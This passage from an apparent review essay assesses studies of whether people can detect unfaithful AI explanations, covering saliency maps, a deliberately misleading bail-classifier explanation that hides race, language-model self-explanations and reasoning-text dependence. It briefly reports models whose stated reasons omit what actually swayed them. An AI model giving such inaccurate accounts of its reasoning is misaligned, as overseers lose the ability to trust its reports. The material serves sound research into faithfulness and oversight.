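| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions. The difference between no salads and four could have arisen by chance (p is about 0.09). If the effect is real, it shows that people reward an explanation for being there, but not that they accept false ones, since the statement that an algorithm needs the details it asks for is true, though unhelpful. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers include a placebic explanation as a baseline, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to read.

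### A bail classifier that hides race and gender

An unfaithful explanation can also omit what would make a reader object. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier out of readable if-then rules. It used race and gender, among other facts, to predict which defendants were risky to release on bail. One rule applied only to African American defendants and labelled men who did not pay rent "risky".

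The researchers then built an explanation of this classifier from a second set of rules. An algorithm searched for short rules that agreed with the classifier's decisions as often as possible. The rules could not use race or gender, and the algorithm favored rules that included facts experts expect to matter, such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

Such an explanation can have high fidelity, which the paper defines as how often the explanation's rules and the classifier give the same decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that fidelity can be perfect even when the explanation misleads people about which features the classifier uses. This happens when the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden ones. Suppose that, in the loan example, the applicants with a good postcode were exactly those with a high income. The rule "high income" would then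 match every decision of a lender who looked mainly at the postcode. No real applicant's file would reveal the difference, so finding it would require a counterfactual test on an invented applicant.

Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier after seeing the misleading explanation than after seeing the classifier's own rules. If 9.8 is the ratio of the percentages who trusted the classifier in each group, at most about 10% of those who saw the real rules trusted it.

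The experts who saw rules based on race sensibly rejected them, and those who saw acceptable rules sensibly accepted them. The experiment shows that a misleading explanation can persuade people with professional knowledge of the subject. It can't show how well they detect unfaithfulness, because they were experts on bail and nothing they saw would have revealed how this classifier worked.

### Participants who had the true importances

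Telling participants what the model relies on can make such a fault detectable. In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust* (2022 or later), Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people from their social networks to predict school students' grades. The underlying model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers edited LIME and SHAP explanations by hand so that they either matched the model's true feature importances or differed substantially from them. According to the procedure, participants used both the true importances and the explanation to make their predictions, so they could have spotted a false explanation by comparing the two.

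Participants' reported trust did not differ significantly whether they saw accurate explanations, false ones or none. The researchers also calculated "behaviour-based trust", the share of a participant's decisions that were appropriate. This share was higher with either type of explanation than with none, and did not differ significantly between accurate and false ones. Judging by the reported p-values, it was slightly higher with false SHAP explanations than with accurate ones.

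"Behaviour-based trust" is a misleading name for this measure. Someone who distrusts a false explanation and uses the true importances would receive a high trust score for making appropriate decisions. Equal scores could therefore mean that participants ignored the false explanations, or that neither true nor false explanations affected their predictions much. The main analysis also treated each person's scores in the three conditions as if they came from three different people. That usually makes differences between conditions harder to detect, which matters here because the main finding is that there were none.

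Wang and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning that an explanation changes little when the input changes little. Participants saw two slight changes to a student's details, while the explanation either stayed much the same or changed a lot. They made significantly more appropriate decisions with the stable explanations, but did not report trusting them more. People can see this kind of fault only by comparing several explanations. The lower scores with the unstable explanations suggest that the large changes made them harder to use, whether or not anyone concluded that they were unfaithful.

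### Students, doctors and a displayed faithfulness score

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) combined high and low faithfulness with highlights that did or did not fit expert knowledge. The participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined advising an organisation on whether to adopt image classifiers. The models were fictional. The researchers drew the highlights by hand and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

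Participants also read how to interpret a faithfulness score and then saw one for each explanation, either very low (for example, 0.05) or very high (0.95). The experiment therefore tests whether people use information about faithfulness when they are given it, not whether they can detect an unfaithful explanation themselves.

Doctors were the experts at telling two lung conditions apart on chest X-rays. The researchers made the students the experts at telling male from female monarch butterflies by teaching only them what to look for, such as the black spots on a male's hindwings. Participants rated each model on a five-point scale from "reject" (−2) to "recommend" (2). The table shows how much the average rating rose when one feature of the explanation improved and the other stayed the same.

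| Improvement | Butterflies: doctors (laypeople) | Butterflies: students (experts) | X-rays: students (laypeople) | X-rays: doctors (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight in the right place, high faithfulness score | −0.10 | 1.50 | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| Highlight in the right place, low faithfulness score | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Higher faithfulness score, highlight in the right place | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
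| Higher faithfulness score, highlight in the wrong place | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The researchers conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, and experts on whether the highlight fits what they know. The claim about experts has good support. All four of the experts' responses to a well-placed highlight were significant, and a third task, in which both groups learned to tell monarch butterflies from viceroys, gave similar results.

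Only part of this behaviour is a mistake. When the faithfulness score is high, the highlight is a good guide to what the model used, so a doctor should prefer a model that relies on the right part of the lung. When the score is 0.05, the highlight is almost worthless as evidence about the model, so its position shouldn't matter. The doctors still rated models 1.11 points higher on average when such a highlight was in the right place, even though they had the information they needed to disregard it.

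The claim about laypeople is weak. Only one of their four responses to the faithfulness score, the 0.80 for doctors looking at butterflies with misplaced highlights, was significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. (The corrected threshold is 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The paper prints 0.0001 but uses the correct figure to mark which results are significant.) The students barely used the score for X-rays, where the study did not manipulate expertise.

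Doctors responded more to the score than students did in both tasks. Averaged over the two positions of the highlight, the effect for doctors was about 0.6 points on butterflies and 0.5 on X-rays, compared with 0.3 and 0.2 for students. The paper doesn't test this difference, and with so few people it may be chance, but it doesn't fit the idea that expertise makes people neglect faithfulness. It is also unclear who counted as a layperson. According to the paper, the analysis kept only people who misclassified all four images, which someone guessing would do about once in 16 attempts. But the p-values for the butterfly task correspond to including about 20 of the 22 doctors, so the actual rule was probably looser.

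It also isn't obvious how a low score should affect trust in the model. A low score means the explanation is unreliable, which isn't evidence that a 97% accurate model is bad. An adviser could reasonably reject the model because its workings remain unknown, or recommend it because it is accurate. A question about trust in the explanation would have had a clearer right answer.

### Unfaithful or merely implausible?

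The signs that people responded to faulty explanations come mainly from the random words and the misplaced saliency maps, where the fault was visible. These faults made the explanations less plausible as well as less faithful, so people who judged only by plausibility would have reacted the same way. For example, an offensive-language classifier is likely to rely on insults, so its faithful highlights fall on words that readers already consider offensive.

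Implausible explanations can reduce people's trust in a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) varied whether explanations of an image classifier made sense to people. Participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations made less sense, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. This reaction would lead people to reject both random highlights and faithful explanations of a strange model.

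The hotel reviews are harder to explain this way. Participants had little idea which words indicate a fake review, yet they followed the machine somewhat more often with the real heatmap than with the random one. They may have disliked shading on words like "the". But the real heatmap was also more consistent, regardless of how plausible it looked. The machine gave each word a fixed weight, so a heavily weighted word would tend to be shaded whenever it appeared, while random shading followed no pattern. If participants noticed this over 20 reviews, the gap in how often they followed the machine should have grown from the first review to the last, which researchers could check in data of this kind.

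A better test would compare faithful and unfaithful explanations that look equally sensible, as Papenmeier and colleagues propose for future work. Researchers could train two classifiers that give the same labels to a set of tweets, one relying on insults and the other on a planted hashtag. Highlights on the insults would look the same for both classifiers but be faithful only for the first. To tell the two apart, participants would need other evidence, such as how each classifier labels a few tweets in which the insult and the hashtag point to different labels. If participants trusted the unfaithful highlights less than the faithful ones only after seeing those tweets, the highlights' appearance could not explain the difference.

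A similar comparison would be possible with language models. None of the experiments in this section replaced a model's explanation of its own answer (ChatGPT wrote the Eurovision explanations, but for an AI that did not exist). In the earlier temple-mound example, a professor's opinion changed the model's answer from "Mississippian" to "Hohokam". Researchers could show some participants an explanation that mentions the professor's influence and others an equally fluent one that cites only archaeology. Half of each group would also see how the model answered the same question without the professor's opinion. Readers of the archaeological explanation could then work out that it left something out, even if they knew nothing about the Hohokam.

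## Asking people what the model relied on

If people's trust doesn't change when an explanation is faulty, researchers can't tell from that alone whether people missed the fault. They can instead ask participants about the model itself and check the answers against tests on the model. Participants might name the feature the model used, decide whether it learned a false cue, or predict its output on an altered input.

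### Picture or caption

In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that used only the picture and another that used only the caption. The picture model was right 90% of the time when given the picture alone, and the caption model was right 98% of the time when given the caption alone. Given only the other half, both were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

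Sixteen people each did eight tasks, one for each combination of the two models and four types of saliency map. In each task, they saw an image whose caption matched the picture, along with the model's prediction and the map, and said whether the model had used the picture or the caption. The gradient map shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The researchers computed the fourth map to minimize infidelity when either half of the image is removed.

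| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Each map received 32 answers, so the percentages correspond to 15, 16, 17 and 28 correct answers. The first three totals differ by at most two answers and are all at the level of guessing. Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with how well people do, but the agreement depends on the fourth map alone.

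That map may also have been easier to read because it only showed the effect of removing either the picture or the caption, the same two options participants chose between. Some of the other maps marked both, so people had to judge which mattered more.

A participant who just named the brighter half would do well with the fourth map, but would answer wrongly if a map highlighted the wrong half. So the experiment shows that people can learn what a model used from a clear and faithful map, but not that they would notice a false one. To test that, researchers could add maps that highlight the wrong half and show participants how the model labels a picture of a frog captioned "bird". The picture model would answer "frog", so an attentive participant could reject a map that highlighted the caption.

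### When the map contains the answer

If people do badly with a saliency map, the map may be unfaithful or they may be unable to use it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They compared SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps with an "oracle" map, which they generated by simple rules to point to the right answer. GradCAM highlights the regions of an image that the network's last layers responded to.

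The 42 participants had some machine learning experience and did two tasks. In the first, they compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on images in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train". Participants studied 32 images with both models' predictions, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right about a given image and three about which model a company should deploy. In the second task, they predicted whether a model's answer would change after the researchers blurred a large block of the image.

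In the first task, the oracle highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a bus or train, and some other object if it had not. The difference between the two models' maps always showed which model was right about the image. In the blurring task, the oracle was only a strong hint. It highlighted the vehicle if the model had detected one and placed highlights at random otherwise, to suggest that blurring would make no difference.

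Some groups saw maps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the test. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Map | Choosing a model, maps while studying | Choosing a model, maps throughout | Blurring, maps while studying | Blurring, maps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% | 63.1% | 58.3% |
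| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

A group without maps scored 67.8% on the first task and 56.9% on the second. No group differed significantly from it after correction for multiple comparisons, but each group had only about six people. Based on the published intervals, the benefit of having the oracle throughout could be anywhere from −5 to 21 percentage points on the first task and from −5 to 27 on the second, so the oracle may have helped a great deal. These ranges are too narrow, because they treat several answers from one person as independent.

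The errors people made when the oracle's maps contained the answer are more informative, because adding information to the maps could not have prevented them. The six people who had the oracle throughout the first task answered 68 of 90 questions correctly. If they got half of their 18 deployment questions right, they missed 13 of the 72 questions whose answers were in the maps. Im and colleagues report that participants interpreted the oracle in widely varying ways, although its rules were simple.

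The oracle was informative but not necessarily faithful. When a model failed to detect a bus or train, the researchers highlighted another object whether or not that object had influenced the model. The comparison therefore shows that people can fail to use a map that contains the answer, but it doesn't show how they would do with a map known to be faithful.

The paper also says that explanations helped people describe the models, but the evidence is mixed. With oracle maps, 5 of 12 people mentioned that one model confused cars or other vehicles with buses and trains, compared with 1 of 6 without maps and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. In the blurring task, 5 of 6 people without maps noticed that a negative prediction stayed negative, compared with 4 of 12 with the oracle and 3 of 24 with the other maps. Participants who had maps throughout tended to interpret each map separately, which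 may have distracted them from a pattern visible in the predictions.

### Spotting a false cue

Developers often hope that explanations will show when a model has learned a false cue, like the snow in the wolf photographs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

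Participants gave a normal model a median rating of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that this model's maps did not highlight what they had expected, so many had noticed something. Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants did not firmly reject the model, but a two-point fall in the median with two of the three methods is a substantial response. For a model trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, and participants mostly based their decision on its visibly wrong predictions.

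A second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used 200 participants and added a control group that saw only predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible false cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two other methods. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen beforehand, such as stripes, and the other method lists the training images that most influenced the output. The table gives the median recommendations.

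| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | False-cue model, no warning | Normal model, warning | False-cue model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. This is correct if rejection means a median rating below 3. But without a warning, participants shown SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while the control group rated them equally, so these explanations seem to have helped participants distinguish the models a little. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models equally, as general distrust would.

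Like trust, a recommendation is only an indirect sign of whether someone found the cue. Asking participants which part of the image the model relied on would have shown whether they had.

Even someone who reads the map carefully can easily conclude that a model relied on a cue it didn't use. The researchers checked each model by adding a cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and counting how often the output switched to the class linked with it. They called a model normal if this happened less than 10% of the time and spurious if it happened more than 85% of the time. They then compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity, maps from spurious models scored from 0.47 to 0.88, and those from normal models scored from 0.41 to 0.81.

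### Predicting and editing

Predicting a model's output is a harder test, because participants need to know how the model will behave and not only which parts of the input it used. Hase and Bansal compared five types of explanation in 39 tests taken by 32 students, using film reviews and records of people's incomes. LIME improved predictions for the income data by 11.3 percentage points (±8.8). Explanations that pointed to a similar known example improved predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6). The other effects were not statistically significant. The paper reports 20 comparisons from two overlapping groupings of the same answers, so about one significant result could arise by chance, and neither improvement would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

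One item shows how an explanation can be correct and still not help. The model labeled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." It labeled an edited version negative, which began "A teary film" and ended with "vibrant with devoid events". A method called Anchor, which looks for a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, gave the rule that a review like this is positive if it contains "bittersweet". That may well be true of the model, but the rule doesn't cover reviews without the word. After seeing one of the explanations, 7 of 13 people predicted the new label correctly, and none of the methods improved on the earlier guesses.

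Arora and colleagues gave people much more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants guessed whether a classifier would call a hotel review fake or genuine, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience it described. They could watch the classifier's output change as they typed. They also saw explanations for the 20 training reviews, but not for the 10 test reviews.

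Two groups saw explanations from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, the classifier that participants were trying to influence. The linear model gave the same label as BERT for 88.2% of a set of hotel reviews. One group saw the linear model's word weights as highlights. The other saw these highlights and lists of the 20 words the linear model associated most strongly with each label.

| Explanation during training | Guessed BERT's label | Label flipped by editing, training | Label flipped by editing, test |
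|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Imitation's word weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. But people who had seen the word lists flipped the label in 31.6% of test reviews, significantly more than the 12.4% for people without explanations. They had learned some words that affected BERT's label without learning to predict the label for a whole review.

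Integrated gradients helped participants while the highlights were on the screen but not afterwards, so people could use the highlights without learning anything that carried over to new reviews. LIME didn't help even while its highlights were visible, although participants followed them closely. When their first edit replaced a word, that word was in the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time. Edits to words highlighted by LIME lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the other methods, which suggests that the problem was partly LIME's choice of words, not only how people used them.

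### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

In the usual test for language models, an observer predicts the model's answer to a related question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design like Hase and Bansal's, in which the observer predicts first without the model's explanation and then with it.

Chen and colleagues' precision score covers only predictions made with an explanation, so a reader who could have guessed the answers without one would raise it. People can, however, mark a question "unsimulatable" if the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. The researchers also measure generality, which reflects whether an explanation helps with questions unlike the original, because a model could otherwise score well with explanations so narrow that they hardly apply to anything else.

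*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the improvement over a baseline without explanations. It tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly drawn from real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two facts. To compare cases with different baselines, the researchers calculated

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

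If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the models, corresponding to the rise of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points reported earlier. They also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 42.8% for diabetes.

The observers in this study were five language models. The gains show that the explanations contain usable information about the behaviour of the models they explain, but not that a person reading the same text would find and apply it. The studies of saliency maps give good reason to test this separately.

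Explanations caused all five observers to predict wrongly in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models. Self-explanations helped both predict a model's answers to altered questions, and made the people more confident. How much the explanations helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions and on who was predicting. Without explanations, observers tended to expect the model to repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when that answer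 was wrong.

This is direct evidence that people can learn something useful from a model's account of itself. But even an explanation that gave the wrong reason might help, by prompting people to consider that the answer could change. Comparing these explanations with equally fluent ones that give false reasons would show how much of the benefit depends on the content being true.

### From predictability to faithfulness

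*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is reasonable, but an observer could still predict well without a faithful explanation or poorly with one.

The simplest way to predict a model's outputs without using its explanations is to rely on prior knowledge. If a model diagnoses heart disease correctly 90% of the time, an accurate cardiologist who ignores its explanations and gives her own diagnosis will predict about 90% of its outputs. This is why Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

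An explanation can also reveal the model's output without showing what the model relied on. Im and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a map highlights the top half of an image whenever a model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who learns this pattern can predict every output from the map, even if the bird was in the bottom half and the model never used the top. Hiding the explanations during the test, as Arora and colleagues did, prevents this.

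Subtracting a baseline removes the effect of prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model reported its own reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacement explanations produced 88% to 95% as much normalized gain as the originals. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 31.7% with replacement explanations and 35.9% with the model's own.

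A model's own explanations were better than another model's in all five model families, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from another model, which had no access to the first model's computation, provided most of the gain. These borrowed explanations may still be true, because two models trained on similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. In that case, the size of the gain is stronger evidence that the models are alike than that either can report on itself.

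People may also predict a model's output poorly even when the explanation is faithful. Arora and colleagues also tested a logistic regression, whose word weights and starting value completely determine its output. People who had seen the weights as highlights guessed 54.5% of the labels correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. The weights were faithful, but nobody can learn thousands of them from 20 reviews and add them up mentally.

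The observer may also lack a fact the explanation was not meant to supply. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model generates the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is perfectly faithful, the observer still needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

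Some prediction errors come from randomness in the model's answers. The same researchers asked Qwen3-32B each question many times and calculated that an observer who always predicted its most common answer would achieve a normalized gain of 77.8%. Even perfect knowledge of the model's tendencies would therefore leave more than a fifth of the baseline error, so the measured gain of 35.6% should be compared with 77.8% rather than 100%.

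## Asking people which reasoning steps mattered

A model's reasoning text can run to hundreds of sentences, and readers usually assume that each sentence depends on the earlier ones that justify it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on. Their participants did little better than guessing. The implications for faithfulness depend on how the researchers decided which sentences mattered.

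### Deleting one sentence at a time

Two reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 (32B), solved 15 school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. They got every problem right. The researchers split the 30 reasoning texts into sentences, picked a target sentence, and did the following for each earlier sentence:

1. They deleted it and kept everything else before the target.
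2. They let the model continue from there and kept only the first new sentence.
3. They asked another language model to rate how similar in meaning the new sentence was to the target, on a scale up to 10.
4. They counted a rating of 2 or less as a dependence and a rating of 8 or more as none, and ignored anything in between.

The models ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next word, so random sampling could not cause a change. The researchers checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the judge every time. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

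Each question asked participants which of four earlier sentences a target sentence depended on. The target depended on only one, and the researchers drew the other three at random. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the new sentence the model wrote when the correct sentence was missing.

In the paper's main example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the weekly total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants chose between these sentences:

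- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The answer is C. With C removed, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The model can still write the target without B, because the problem also gives the distance of 60 metres. Most readers would be tempted by B, though, since no other option mentions that distance. The hint might lead a careful reader to rule out B, because it shows the model turning to planning rather than to a different number, but it gives little reason to prefer C to D.

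### Results for 80 graduates

The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and each answered the same 50 questions. The top half earned a bonus and the top quarter a larger one. The last column of the table compares each average with the 25% expected from guessing, using the variation between participants.

| Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people | Distance from 25% |
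|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 29.0% | 8.6 points | 4 standard errors above |
| From Qwen-3 | 20.9% | 7.3 points | 5 standard errors below |
| From DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 16.6 points | 7 standard errors above |

Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Accuracy had no significant relationship with education, a scientific background, familiarity with reasoning text, how often people used AI, or how well they expected to do. Taking longer over a question did not help either. Levy and colleagues conclude that even exceptional ability gives no advantage, but they did not recruit anyone on that basis. Everyone had a degree, and only 12 people were unfamiliar with reasoning text, so comparisons between groups were unlikely to reveal a difference.

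On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the main text. The latest version, from August 2025, still has both figures. The main text is probably correct, because 40% of 25 questions is 10, whereas 42% would be 10.5.

### Were people guessing?

Participants did slightly better than chance on these 50 questions, but it is uncertain whether they would on another set. Their average was four standard errors above chance, but that calculation allows only for differences between people, and all 80 saw the same questions. Success must have varied a lot between questions, given how often participants agreed on a wrong answer. If the success rates of the 50 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for new questions of the same kind would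 run from about 23% to 35%.

Participants weren't guessing, since guessers would have scored about 25% on both models. On the Qwen-3 questions, they reliably preferred sentences that made no difference, which suggests that they followed a rule of their own that happened to work better for DeepSeek-R1.

The claim that everyone failed is also too strong for the DeepSeek-R1 questions. The averages imply that there were about 24 of these questions. With that many, chance alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points, compared with the actual 16.6. Some people were therefore really better than others, and a score one standard deviation above the average was 54%. But the published figures imply almost no correlation between people's scores on the two models, so whatever helped them with DeepSeek-R1 did not help with Qwen-3.

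The results for majority answers were similar. The majority was right on 10 of 25 questions (40%), and guessing would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that agreement helps. It gives no reason to trust a consensus, since the majority was wrong on the other 15 questions.

### What a deletion can detect

A sentence can change without the reasoning changing. In one question, a model works out how many of 16 dance students take jazz, and the target sentence divides 16 by 4. When the researchers removed an earlier sentence, the model started to multiply by 0.25 instead, which is the same calculation. They still counted the target sentence as depending on the removed one. They also regenerated only the target sentence, so we can't tell from the labels whether the rest of the solution, or the answer, would have changed.

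At temperature 0, a tiny influence can look decisive. Suppose a model is 51% likely to start its next sentence with "Wait" and 49% likely to start it with "Therefore". If deleting an earlier sentence reverses those figures, the model writes a completely different sentence, although the probabilities moved by only two points. This may explain the result for a question about the price of 16 glasses. After 17 sentences, including a complete calculation, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" The influential sentence was the first one, "Okay, let's see." Most participants chose a sentence that worked out the discounted price, and it's hard to see what in the text could have led them to the right answer. Sampling each continuation many times at a higher temperature would show how much the deletion changed the probabilities.

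A sentence can matter even if deleting it alone changes nothing. In a problem about sheep in three cities, most participants thought that the target depended on the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting that sentence had no effect, but the model had repeated the same fact just before the target. If either copy is enough, removing them one at a time will make both look irrelevant. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reduces this problem by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered. A step that only repeats its context should have little effect in the first test but may have a large effect in the second.

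Even when a fact appears only once, deleting it may not remove its effect, because the model can recall it from training. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the models themselves. They trained a model to find one reasoning step less probable, then asked for the answer without any reasoning text. They counted the step as important if the probability of the original answer fell. In a user study, these steps did not match well with the ones people found plausible, a second sign that readers' choices differ from the results of tests on the model. The ground truth is noisy here too. For one combination of model and dataset, the training lowered the probability of the steps by only 21% on average, and a model with two ways to reach an answer may keep the answer after losing one.

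### Logical support and influence

The participants were probably looking for the sentence that justified the target, which is how people normally read an argument. The deletion test measures which sentence made the model write it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, treat these as separate quantities. They first work out which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. They then divide the model's dependence on its earlier steps into two parts:

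total dependence = dependence on the steps that justify the later one + dependence on other earlier steps

They consider the reasoning text less faithful when the second part makes up a larger share of the total. By this standard, the text about the glasses is itself at fault, because "Okay, let's see" gives no reason to doubt a calculation. A reader could understand every logical connection in the text and still get the question wrong.

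The 29% score may therefore reflect both people misreading the text and the text being misleading about the model. Sorting the 50 questions by whether the influential sentence also justifies the target would help separate these causes. If people did well only when the sentence justifies the target, they would be reading the logic correctly, and the problem would be the text.

Levy and colleagues say that people must be able to find these dependencies to understand the model's process. That is reasonable for a complete account of how the model wrote its text. But someone who wants to know why the model arrived at 540 metres may only need to know that it multiplied 60 by 9, not which filler phrase prompted which sentence.

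### Importance for the final answer

For most users, the steps that matter are those that affected the answer, but on easy problems there may be none. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that the later steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

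Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure how much each step changes the probability of the final answer. They call this its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = probability of the final answer after the step − probability before it

To estimate the probabilities, they had the model continue its text 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set the problem up wrong, a sentence with an advantage of zero. It later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. Both sentences look like routine self-checks, but the second exposed a wrong sign.

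When the true probability is near 50%, two estimates from fifty continuations each can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them combine results from many neighbouring steps. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points.

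By this definition, only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential. Such steps were less common in GSM8K solutions than in solutions to harder competition problems, which almost always contained at least one. Most sentences in the GSM8K solutions that participants read therefore probably made no difference to the answer. In a cue test, adding an expert's opinion to the prompt cut the share of responses with a consequential step from 58% to 15%.

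Advantage has its own blind spot, because a step can be essential and still have an advantage near zero. If a model is almost certain to carry out a necessary calculation, the probability before the step already takes this into account. The paper proves the relationship:

difference from writing some other step = advantage / (1 − probability of writing this step)

Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time, and the step's advantage is 0.05. The right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, so the model is 50 percentage points more likely to reach the answer with this step than with an alternative. "Would the model have failed without this step?" and "Did this step change where the model was heading?" can have different answers, so a study should tell participants which question they are answering.

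### Can a reader see which steps were consequential?

For each step, Du and colleagues gave language models the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and the step itself, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. No people took part. Plain accuracy would have been a misleading score, because a judge who called every step unimportant would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers therefore ranked the steps by estimated importance and measured what share of the top-ranked steps were consequential, averaged over the whole ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of all steps that are consequential.

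Because the labels come from a limited number of continuations, the researchers also calculated a noise ceiling. They split the 50 continuations from each point into two halves, then used one half to rank the steps and the other to decide which steps were consequential. Without noise, the two halves would agree perfectly and the score would be 1. The actual score was about 0.6, so a judge that scored 0.6 would do as well as a second, smaller run of the same measurement. A judge that knew the exact probabilities could probably score above this ceiling, because a ranking based on 25 continuations is itself noisy.

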